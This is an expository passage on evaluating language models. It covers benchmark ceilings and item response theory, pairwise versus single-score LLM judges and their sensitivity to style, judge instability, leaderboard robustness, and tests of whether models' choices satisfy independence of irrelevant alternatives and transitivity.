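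In Ovcharov's exam, the gap between two models depended on which questions were included. On the questions that Haiku could answer from the options alone, GPT-5.6 scored 96.0% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.5% when they saw the full question. On the remaining questions, they scored 95.8% and 74.0%. Including the easily guessed questions therefore made the models look more similar, since the gap was 5.5 percentage points on those questions and 21.8 points on the rest. Some of the larger gap might come from how the questions were filtered. The filter kept questions on which Haiku's choices were usually wrong, and Sonnet's choices resembled Haiku's more than GPT-5.6's did.

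Near the ceiling of a test, even large differences in ability have little effect on scores. Item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate the ability of respondents and the difficulty of questions together, describes this with a curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, two models with abilities of 3 and 4 answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 95% and 98% of the time, but a question of difficulty 3.5 correctly 38% and 62% of the time. Balepur and colleagues recommend using such estimates to select questions that still separate models, and to find faulty questions, which weak models may answer correctly more often than strong models do. Wrong answer keys also matter more near the ceiling. If 4% of the keys are wrong,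 a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%, and a higher score suggests that the model has learned the errors.

The ceiling also limits how much a model can appear to gain from seeing the options. Raman and colleagues calculate this gain as the multiple-choice score above chance minus 0.75 times the free-answer score. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% on free answers, so even a perfect multiple-choice score would have meant a gain of only 17 points. A model that scored 40% on free answers could gain up to 45 points. A small gain for a strong model therefore doesn't show that it makes little use of the options.

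Removing the answer options can make a test useful again when models already score near the top. On the GPQA Diamond questions that can be answered without options, Chandak and colleagues found that removing them lowered scores by more than 20 points, with the best models of mid-2025 reaching about 60%. Losing the chance to guess should account for about half of a 20-point drop, since a model that knows 60% of the answers should score 70% with four options by guessing a quarter of the rest correctly. The remainder reflects ruling out wrong options, using clues in the options, and recognising answers that the model could not produce.

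## Judging answers in pairs or one at a time

When a question has a reference answer, a judge only has to check whether a new answer matches it. Essays and advice usually have no reference answer, so the judge has to assess their quality, either by comparing two answers directly or by scoring each one separately. The two methods often rank the same answers differently, and they fail in different ways.

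### How the two procedures work

Suppose two models have each described the same kettle, following a brief to state its capacity and power rating in at most 80 words. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains the brief, the criterion and both descriptions, labelled A and B. Tripathi and colleagues instructed the judge to reply "A" or "B" if one answer was better and "C" for a tie, and to ignore length and order. They ran the prompt with the answers in both orders and combined the probabilities of the three letters. In single-answer judging, the prompt contains the brief, the criterion and one description, and the judge returns a number, in their case from 1 to 7. The description with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie.

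In pairwise judging, a tie can also arise because the verdict changes with the order in which the two descriptions are shown. Suppose a judge gives description A a 90% probability of being better in one order and 45% in the other. If the researcher records a verdict for each order, A wins once and loses once, so the result is a tie. If the researcher averages the probabilities first, A wins with 67.5%. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these methods using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer "better", "equal" or "worse". Averaging the probabilities before deciding the verdict raised the model's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

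### The case for each procedure

Pairwise judging makes small differences visible. If only one of two descriptions includes the power rating, the judge can notice that the other omits it. The judge also doesn't need a stable idea of what a score of 6 means. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated the highest reliability that a single judge could reach with any number of test questions. This ceiling was 0.986 for pairs judged in both orders, but only 0.600 to 0.798 for single scores. Replacing a generic scoring rubric with one written for the benchmark raised the single-score ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. These figures measure only reliability, so they don't show that the pairwise verdicts were right.

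Scoring answers one at a time can apply an absolute standard, so it can show that both answers are bad. Some tasks also have nothing to compare. For example, an AI agent that checks each step before taking the next usually has only one candidate step and has to judge whether that step is acceptable.

Single scores also require fewer prompts. Scoring 21 models' answers to one question takes 21, while comparing every pair takes 210, or 420 if each pair is judged in both orders. Researchers can compare only some of the pairs, but then they need a scoring model to link the results, and the verdicts may form cycles that no set of scores can reproduce.

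The last argument for single scores is that a judge who sees only one answer can't be distracted by a second. Style is a likely distraction, because two answers of similar quality may differ more in tone than in what the judge is supposed to assess.

### What happens when the style changes

Tripathi and colleagues tested this with four open models as judges, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions with answers from six older models. Each judge first chose between two answers. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of three styles, without changing its facts or correcting its errors, and asked the judge to choose again. The table shows how often the rewritten answer won.

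| Style of the rewritten answer | Pairwise verdicts that flipped | Score-based verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Pairwise judgments flipped more often than scores for every judge and style. Pairwise flip rates ranged from 25.5% to 42.5%, and score-based rates from 7.0% to 12.0%. Larger judges were not consistently more resistant. In pairwise judging, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model flipped 37.8% of the time, compared with 32.8% for its smaller relative.

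Some of the flips may have been justified. The quality of the MT-Bench answers has not been verified, and a confident rewrite may also be clearer. A neutral rewrite would probably reverse some close verdicts too, so the added style may not account for the full 35%.

A second experiment avoided the first problem by using answers that software could check for quality. Each of the 400 prompts combined a question with three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The original and rewritten answers followed all three instructions, and the judges were asked only to assess how well they did so. In pairs, the judges still favoured the rewritten versions. Assertive wording swayed the larger judges most, while the smaller ones often favoured elaborate wording. These are the equally good answers mentioned earlier, which tied in 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons and 85% to 93%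 of score comparisons.

### Whether the scores are robust or merely coarse

A verdict based on scores might stay the same when an answer's style changes, either because the judge ignores style or because its scores are too coarse to register small differences of any kind. Ties between equally good answers are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires testing the judge on answers that differ in quality.

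Tripathi and colleagues ran such a test with the two larger judges. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with another that broke one, two or three of them. Both pairwise comparison and scoring generally identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several instructions. The researchers then made only the worse answer more assertive. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply when that answer broke one or two instructions, while score-based accuracy stayed about the same. The scores therefore reflected quality and were not merely coarse, at least for this kind of error.

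However, a missing paragraph is easy to notice without a second answer. Scoring works less well when the difference is subtler. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot appropriately uses what it knows about a user. Each of its 403 pairs contains one appropriate answer and one that uses this information too much, too little or wrongly. Five judges compared the two answers in each pair and also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5.

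| Procedure | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 63.0% | 35.9% | 1.1% |
| Pairwise comparison | 89.0% | Not offered | 11.0% |

When the scores differed, the better answer almost always had the higher one, but the two answers often tied. Pairwise comparison picked the better answer much more often, but it also made ten times as many errors. Counting a tie as half right would give scoring an accuracy of 81%, still below the 89% for pairwise comparison. But scoring is preferable if a wrong verdict is much worse than no verdict.

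A ranking can also be stable but inaccurate. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench models by pairwise comparison and by score, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. These models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking and less in the score-based one. However, the three lowest-ranked models by score included GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, so the score-based ranking seems to have been inaccurate even before the answers were changed.

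### Asking the same judge again

The experiments above changed the answers, but a judge's verdict can also change when the answers stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge two answers to each of 29 questions. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, all at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of comparisons that differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair.

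The flip rate averaged 13.6% across the two judges, but it varied greatly between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had eight questions with rates above 20%. The highest rate was 56%. Rates above 50% were possible because a tie counted as a third verdict. Verdicts on coding, writing and reasoning questions tended to be less stable than those on factual knowledge questions.

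The flip rate understates how often a developer who repeats a comparison as a check will get a different verdict. If a judge chooses the first answer 86% of the time and the second 14% of the time, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

Taking the majority of several runs makes the verdict more stable. On average, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to 90% and eleven to 95%. But for the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 runs were not enough for 95%. Close verdicts need many runs. If a judge prefers an answer 60% of the time, the majority of 11 runs favours that answer only 75% of the time, and the majority of 51 runs about 93%.

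Yagubyan compared the verdicts only with the judge's own majority, so a stable majority can still be wrong. Repeating the judgment does not remove a consistent preference for assertive answers, or the effects of the prompt and the choice of judge. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions.

Yagubyan also found that the average scores of the two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. He concludes that a forced choice can create a winner where the scores show no meaningful difference. Another explanation is that the scores failed to capture real differences. Both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room at the top of the scale. Individual scores were also noisy, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

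The exact figures may not apply to other measurements. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so more typical pairs would probably produce fewer flips. Both judges were small OpenAI models, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, had written half of the answers. The order of the answers also varied randomly between runs, so some flips may come from position bias. The flips that remained at a temperature of 0, when the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, may also come from it.

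### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge picks the one to use. Developers often validate such a judge by checking whether its scores correlate with reference scores across many prompts. This correlation can be high even if the judge always picks the wrong answer. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have a true quality of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard prompt have 0.4 and 0.3. A judge that scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 gives the worse answer the higher score both times, but still achieves a correlation of 0.92 because it scores the answers to the easy prompt higher than the answers to the hard one.

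Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this problem. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 within prompts. To measure how useful the judge was, Landesberg calculated the recovery rate:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

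Recovery is 0% for a judge that picks at random and 100% for one that always picks the best answer. GPT-5 reached 21.0%, picking the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. Part of the problem was that it used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly and set the results against its separate scores for the same answers.

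| | Single scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when there was no tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery when choosing between two answers | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5's scores tied although the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it nearly always made a choice, and its accuracy was 78.5%. It could therefore detect differences that its scores didn't show. This weakens Yagubyan's argument, since nearly equal scores don't prove that a pairwise preference is spurious. It doesn't contradict the distractor experiments, because direct comparison makes a judge more sensitive to small differences, whether or not they are relevant to quality.

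Pairwise comparison did not help in every test. In a smaller test, judges chose among four answers, either by comparing all six pairs or by scoring each answer on its own. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% of the possible gain with comparisons and 26.2% with single scores on 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with single scores on 40 prompts, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's single scores did so much better than in the main test that the two tests must differ in more than size. Still, an advantage in choosing between two answers may not carry over to larger sets of answers.

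The choice of candidate answers also affects how well a judge scores. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though it was no better at telling the other answers apart. Developers should therefore test a judge on answers that are as similar to each other as the ones it will choose between in practice.

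### Getting more out of single scores

Many failures of single scores come from ties, so one remedy is to score each answer several times and average the results. In Landesberg's test with 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Selection accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking ties does not by itself make a judge accurate.

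The probability-weighted average described earlier takes less compute and can separate two answers that have the same most likely score. Wang and colleagues tested four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench and found that the average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. With a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the averages identified the better answer in 72% of those. Extending the scale to 99 points did not reduce the ties between most likely scores.

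This method works less well if the judge explains its reasoning before giving a score. The explanation commits the judge to one view, so nearly all the probability falls on a single score. With averaged scores, Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024 and short explanations, so it doesn't show how today's reasoning models would do.

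Wang and colleagues also tested a procedure between the two formats, in which the judge sees both answers in one prompt and scores each. The table gives each procedure's best accuracy on RewardBench across the different ways the researchers read the scores, with or without an explanation from the judge.

| Judge | One answer per prompt, scored | Two answers per prompt, both scored | Two answers per prompt, one chosen |
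|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 71.0% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% |

The strongest judge did best when it chose directly between two answers, while the three small judges did best when they scored each answer separately. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer. But the pattern partly depends on the dataset. On MT-Bench, Mistral-7B reached 80.4% when it scored two answers together and 74.0% when it scored them separately.

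Another remedy is to give the judge a reference answer to compare with the one it is scoring. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding one to the prompt raised the average accuracy of single scores from 67.8% to 73.6% for 11 open models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the average rose only from 80.0% to 81.7%, which suggests that weaker judges benefit more from a reference.

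A judge can also compare answers to decide what to look for. In the method from *SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), several models first answer the question. The judge compares their answers, turns the differences into criteria and gives each criterion a weight. It then scores every new answer separately on these criteria, using an already evaluated baseline answer as a guide. Four judges were 52% to 61% accurate with ordinary single scores and 65% to 75% accurate with this method. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 57% to 61% when it wrote its own criteria, to 65% when the criteria came from comparing different models' answers, and to 70% when the baseline answer was added. The judge makes the initial comparison once per question, so the work still grows in proportion to the number of answers.

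Pairs can also help train a judge that will later see only one answer at a time. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to decide whether an answer meets a criterion, such as containing no invented facts. For each training example, another model wrote a similar answer that should get the opposite verdict. The contrast shows which feature matters, whereas answers to different questions differ in many ways. Across six criteria, the judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 87.9 after training on single answers alone and 90.4 after training with the added pairs. Training on the pairs alone gave only 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5, so learning to choose between two answers did little to teach the judge when a single answer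 meets the criterion.

### When only an absolute mark will do

A teacher can't replace exam marks with a ranking, because a student's mark should not depend on who else took the exam. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this kind of marking. Four models marked 224 high-school students' answers to mathematics problems, each using a reference solution and a rubric that assigned points to each step.

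| Judge | Same mark as the expert | Off by at least two points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

Ambiguity in the rubric explains little of this. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human marks were identical for 82% of them and never two or more points apart. When Gemini 3 Pro was far off, it often gave partial credit that the rubric didn't allow or overlooked gaps in the logic.

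All four judges did better on language models' solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, matched the expert's mark on 67.6% of them. A judge that performs well on model-written answers may therefore be unreliable when it marks people's work.

### Human judges

People also give different answers in different formats. Tripathi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bansal, Dang and Grover, which found that ratings and rankings implied inconsistent preferences for both human and AI annotators. One likely reason is that raters give two good answers the same score but still prefer one when they see them side by side. Another is that raters notice different features in each format. Someone rating a kettle description alone may check it against the brief, but when comparing it with another may mainly notice which has the livelier style. A researcher who trains a model on rankings and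 then evaluates it with ratings may therefore mistake a difference between the formats for a failure of training.

Human judges also disagree with each other. Yagubyan reports that they agree 81% of the time on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena, the website that ranks models by visitors' votes. A judge model that agrees with human votes 65% of the time would be close to the human rate on Chatbot Arena but well below it on MT-Bench.

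### Leaderboards built on votes

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for one answer or a tie. The website fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and counts a tie as half a win for each model.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how much the top places depend on individual votes. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

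1. They chose two models with similar scores, one inside the top group and one outside it.
2. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between the two, including votes on other models, which affect the scores indirectly.
3. They removed the votes that did most to keep the leading model ahead.
4. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model again to check whether the order had really changed.

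Because of the last step, every reported change is real, although the approximation may miss others. On one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model. MIT's account of the research, *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), gives the number as two votes out of more than 57,000. In some of the most influential votes, the visitor had chosen what looked like the clearly worse answer, perhaps by misclicking.

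These are the votes whose removal affects the ranking most, so the result doesn't mean that any two errors would change it. Suppose one model beats another in 501 of 1,000 votes. Removing three of its wins reverses the order, but removing three votes at random does so only about one time in eight. Such a narrow lead isn't good evidence of a difference anyway, because the margin of error for 1,000 votes is about three percentage points. The finding is a reason to distrust a narrow lead for first place, but it doesn't show that the whole ranking is arbitrary.

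The ranking from MT-Bench, which used expert judges and carefully written questions, was more robust. According to MIT, changing the top model required removing 83 of the 2,575 evaluations, about 3%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain the difference. But they also found that robustness depends on the gaps between the models' scores, and MT-Bench compared only a few models of very different strength. So expert votes would not make first place secure if the two best models were almost equally good.

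Replacing people with judge models doesn't solve the problem either, since Huang and colleagues found that neither human-judged nor model-judged rankings were consistently more robust. Rankings are also at risk of deliberate manipulation. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues showing that a few hundred added votes can change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. They suggest asking voters how confident they are, so that a leaderboard could give less weight to careless or uncertain votes. Publishing the smallest number of votes that would change the top place would also help readers judge how much weight to give that result.

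## Testing whether choices are independent of the other options

A leaderboard or preference ranking gives each item one score. Using these scores to predict choices from a longer list assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when more options are added. People's choices often violate this assumption, and researchers have begun to test whether AI models' choices do too.

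### How an added option can change a choice

Suppose a respondent chooses the debugging task, which is more interesting, as often as the kettle description, which is quicker. The table shows four kinds of third task that could make this split uneven.

| Effect | Task added | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | The same debugging task, reworded | It takes its share almost entirely from debugging |
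| Similarity | A different debugging task | It takes more from debugging than from the kettle |
| Attraction | A slightly duller and slower debugging task | The original debugging task becomes more popular |
| Compromise | A task that is even more interesting and even slower | Debugging gains on the kettle because it is now in the middle |

Luce's rule handles near-duplicates badly, as explained earlier. The economist Gerard Debreu pointed this out in a 1960 review of the book in which Luce proposed it. The usual example adds a blue bus to the options of a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time.

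Amos Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model (1972) avoids the problem. The respondent picks a feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. For example, a commuter who thinks first of privacy takes the car, while one who thinks first of cost keeps both buses and then picks one at random. If privacy and cost are equally likely to come first, the car stays at 50% and each bus gets 25%.

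The attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described in 1982, is a bigger problem for scoring models because it violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make another option more likely to be chosen. Any model in which the respondent picks the option with the highest noisy utility satisfies regularity, as long as the new option doesn't change the other utilities. This is because a task with the highest utility of three would still have the highest if one of the others were removed. If adding a decoy raises debugging's share from 50% to 60%, such a model can't explain the increase, even with unequal variances or correlated noise.

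*The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) recounts an example of the compromise effect from Tversky and Itamar Simonson. People offered a cheap camera and a mid-priced one chose each equally often. When a second group could also choose an expensive camera, about half still took the mid-priced one, and the rest split between the other two. If that split was even, the odds of choosing the mid-priced camera over the cheap one doubled.

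*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports both the compromise effect and the attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now old models, when they chose among job candidates. The compromise effect was strong in GPT-4 and weaker in GPT-3.5. The attraction effect was strongest when the favoured candidate beat the decoy on every numerical qualification, but a first experiment in which GPT-4 chose among mechanical engineers found no attraction effect. In studies of people, too, a badly placed decoy can hide or reverse the effect, so a test with a single decoy can easily miss it.

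### How to run the test

A test of IIA measures the log-odds of A against B, adds a third option C, and measures them again:

1. The researcher chooses two options between which the model is somewhat uncertain. If A almost always wins, the log-odds are hard to estimate.
2. The model chooses between A and B in both orders, and the researcher averages the log-odds.
3. The researcher adds C and again averages over orders in which A and B swap places. Otherwise, a position bias could look like an effect of C.
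4. The model answers every question a second time, which shows how much the log-odds vary when nothing has changed.
5. The researcher subtracts this noise from the observed shift.

The last step is necessary because random variation alone produces some shift, and longer lists may produce more variation than short ones. Rajput and colleagues handle this with squared differences. If d is the shift after adding C, and r₂ and r₃ are the differences between the two runs with two and three options,

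(systematic shift)² = average of [ d² − (r₂² + r₃²) / 2 ]

Suppose the log-odds are 0.80 and 0.90 in the two runs without C, and 1.10 and 1.30 in the two runs with it. The shift between the first runs is 0.30, and its square is 0.09. The repeated runs differ by 0.10 without C and 0.20 with it, so the noise term is (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025. Subtracting this from 0.09 leaves 0.065, and the square root gives a systematic shift of about 0.25. The result for a single question is unreliable, and the value after subtraction can be negative, so the researcher averages these values over many questions before taking the square root.

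### A test with 299,463 calls

Rajput and colleagues at AltSlate Labs applied this method in October 2026 to Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns only a probability for each option, whereas a chat model writes a reply. The tasks were to sort customer messages by what the customer wanted and news articles by topic, not to express preferences. The results therefore show that a system sold for its probabilities can violate IIA, but they don't show how often a chatbot does so when asked what it prefers.

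For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev gave the highest probability. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before the main measurements. They measured shifts on the 647 of 2,500 texts where both labels had a probability of at least 5%. The table shows the results for the two sets of customer messages. The right-hand column gives the average shift when the new option was listed last, with positive numbers indicating a shift towards the correct label.

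| Added option | Typical size of the shift in log-odds | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| A topic from an unrelated field | 0.20 to 0.23 | +0.05 |
| A random label from the same set | 0.20 to 0.21 | +0.03 |
| A label similar to the correct one | 0.26 to 0.31 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| A label similar to the wrong one | 0.24 to 0.32 | +0.10 |
| A paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43 to 0.52 | +0.36 |

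Every added option changed the odds by more than noise could explain, even an unrelated topic that received about 0.1% of the probability. A shift of 0.3 in log-odds would move a probability of 70% to roughly 63% or 76%, which seldom changes the top choice. On the banking messages, adding the paraphrase changed Jev's top choice for 15% of texts, and adding any other option changed it for 5% to 6%. Simply repeating the question changed it for 1%.

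When a label similar to the wrong answer was added, it took probability mainly from that answer, consistent with Tversky's similarity effect. A label similar to the correct answer did not show this pattern when it was listed last. The experiment is a weak test of the attraction effect because the similar labels were not clearly worse versions of the originals.

The paraphrase allowed a direct test of Luce's rule against elimination by aspects. Before the researchers added it, the correct label had an average probability of 0.656.

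| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | about 0.49 | about 0.26 | about 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Observed | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The correct label kept nearly all of its probability, which is close to what elimination by aspects predicts and far from what Luce's rule predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, instead of the expected half. For Jev, the paraphrase was thus a partial substitute for the original. The paraphrases may also have been slightly worse descriptions, since a language model wrote them, though they scored above the original wording for 25% of the texts.

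This violation of IIA is arguably desirable. If the model had satisfied IIA, listing a wrong answer twice would have lowered its confidence in the correct one.

### Longer lists and separate questions

The shift grew steadily as Rajput and colleagues lengthened the list. They filled it either with unrelated labels or with labels from the same field, adding unrelated ones when the same-field labels ran out.

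| Options in the list | Typical shift, unrelated labels | Typical shift, labels from the same field |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

A shift of 1 in log-odds changes a probability of 70% to 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. With 255 options, unrelated labels lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%, while labels from the same field lowered it by only 1.5 points.

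Asking a separate yes/no question about each option nearly eliminated the shifts, which fell below 0.02. But choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than choosing from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% with separate questions and 84.9% with the list.

Rajput and colleagues also tested two small open models. Kev-4B scores each option by itself, so its odds barely moved when they added another. But its accuracy on the difficult texts fell from 74.7% to 57.8% as the number of options grew to 255, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%. Qwen3.5-4B-Base received all the options in a prompt, which is closer to how researchers question a chat model. One added option shifted its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10, far more than Jev's. But it was right only 54.9% of the time with two options, so it may have been unstable mostly because it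 couldn't do the task.

*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on an open text classifier in November and found that IIA failed for both models it examined. It also compared choices from the full list with choices between pairs. In 22% to 38% of the errors on full lists, the correct option had won every pairwise comparison. This can't happen under Luce's rule, because an option that wins every pair has the highest worth and must be the most likely choice from the list. Pairwise results can therefore mislead readers about what a model will choose from a longer list.

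### Economic choices and survey answers

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026), two business-school researchers, tested general-purpose language models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and risk, and calculated an index of independence:

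index = 2 / (1 + e^|shift in log-odds|)

The index is 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as they shift more. At 0.5, the odds have changed by a factor of three. The averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with 0.301 for GPT-4o and 0.503 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The models seldom chose a portfolio that was clearly worse, and the order of their preferences was fairly stable. The added portfolio mostly changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two, which can change their choice between them only when the two are nearly equal.

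The index exaggerates some differences between models because it depends on how decisive they are. One extra percentage point of expected return moved Gemma's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.04. Gemma's index of 0.122 corresponds to a shift of 2.73 in log-odds, or about 1.8 points of return. Llama's index of 0.920 corresponds to a shift of 0.16, or about 4.1 points. These conversions are rough because the published figures are averages, but when shifts are measured in points of return, Gemma, the least consistent model by the index, is more consistent than Llama. The index also isn't corrected for noise, which could lower it for models whose probabilities are estimated from a sample of answers.

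Evidence on surveys is thinner. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis, discusses World Values Survey questions put to PaLM, an older Google model. Removing an answer that the model hardly ever uses can shift the probabilities of the remaining answers. The thesis's figures are illustrative, so they don't establish how large or common the effect is. If the effect is common, leaving out "don't know" could change the balance between "agree" and "disagree" even for a model that rarely picks "don't know".

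### A system built to satisfy the rule

Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce Prism-1, a decision model that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) by design. Prism-1 reads the question with one option at a time and scores that option by the log-odds of "yes" against "no", so adding an option can't change the others' scores. It then applies Luce's rule to the scores.

Teng and colleagues compared it with several other systems on five sets of classification and decision questions. For each question, they tried ten irrelevant options one at a time and checked whether any of them changed the answer from one original option to another.

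| System | Developer | Questions on which an added option moved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | TypeSafe | 10.9% |
| Mercury Decide | Inception | 16.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, trained to answer by letter | Google, with further training by Teng and colleagues | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer by letter | Alibaba, with further training by Teng and colleagues | 11.6% |
| Prism-1 | Teng and colleagues | 0% |

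These figures describe a worst case, because one changed answer in ten attempts was enough to count. They also include some noise. When Jev received identical copies of a question, its answer still changed on 5.1% of questions, about half the figure in the table. Mercury Decide's answer changed on 1.5%.

Prism-1's result of zero follows from its design, so it is more informative to look at whether this independence reduces accuracy. Built on Gemma, Prism-1 was 79.5% accurate, compared with 80.4% for Gemma trained to answer by letter. On Qwen, the figures were 78.0% and 77.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, on a set of tasks absent from the training data, Prism-1 was about four percentage points less accurate on both models. Prism-1's makers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

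### Tests for circular choices

IIA concerns lists of different lengths, but transitivity can fail even if a researcher only asks about pairs. Chawla and colleagues tested transitivity in a September 2026 study with seven open models and four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders, with four wordings and random letters as labels.

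The test measures departures from strong stochastic transitivity. If strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time and the actual rate is 60%, the deficit is 10 points. Chawla and colleagues averaged these deficits over all sets of three items. To estimate the average expected by chance, they fitted a smooth rule that predicts each pair's result from the two items' overall win rates, simulated 1,000 datasets from it and recalculated the deficits.

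The observed deficits were larger than chance predicted in nearly every combination of model and task. This held when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so position bias and differences between prompts can't explain it. The size of the excess varied greatly. Within a fixed wording and order, the typical excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway-car dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Borderline results deserve some caution because the smooth rule is an approximation that uses overall win rates in place of the unknown scores.

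Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single set of utilities can explain the choices, whatever the noise, but as explained earlier, this holds only if the noise has the same distribution for every item. The table shows what different results for three tasks would rule out.

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Thurstone model with equal variances | Thurstone model with a variance for each item |
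|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 85% | Possible | Possible |
| 84% | 57% | 69% | Ruled out | Possible |
| 84% | 57% | 53% | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The second row is the earlier example in which C's utility varied much more than the others'. It has a deficit of 15 points, but one set of mean utilities still explains it. The third row rules out both models because A's win rate against C is lower than both of the other rates, which can't happen with independent normal noise.

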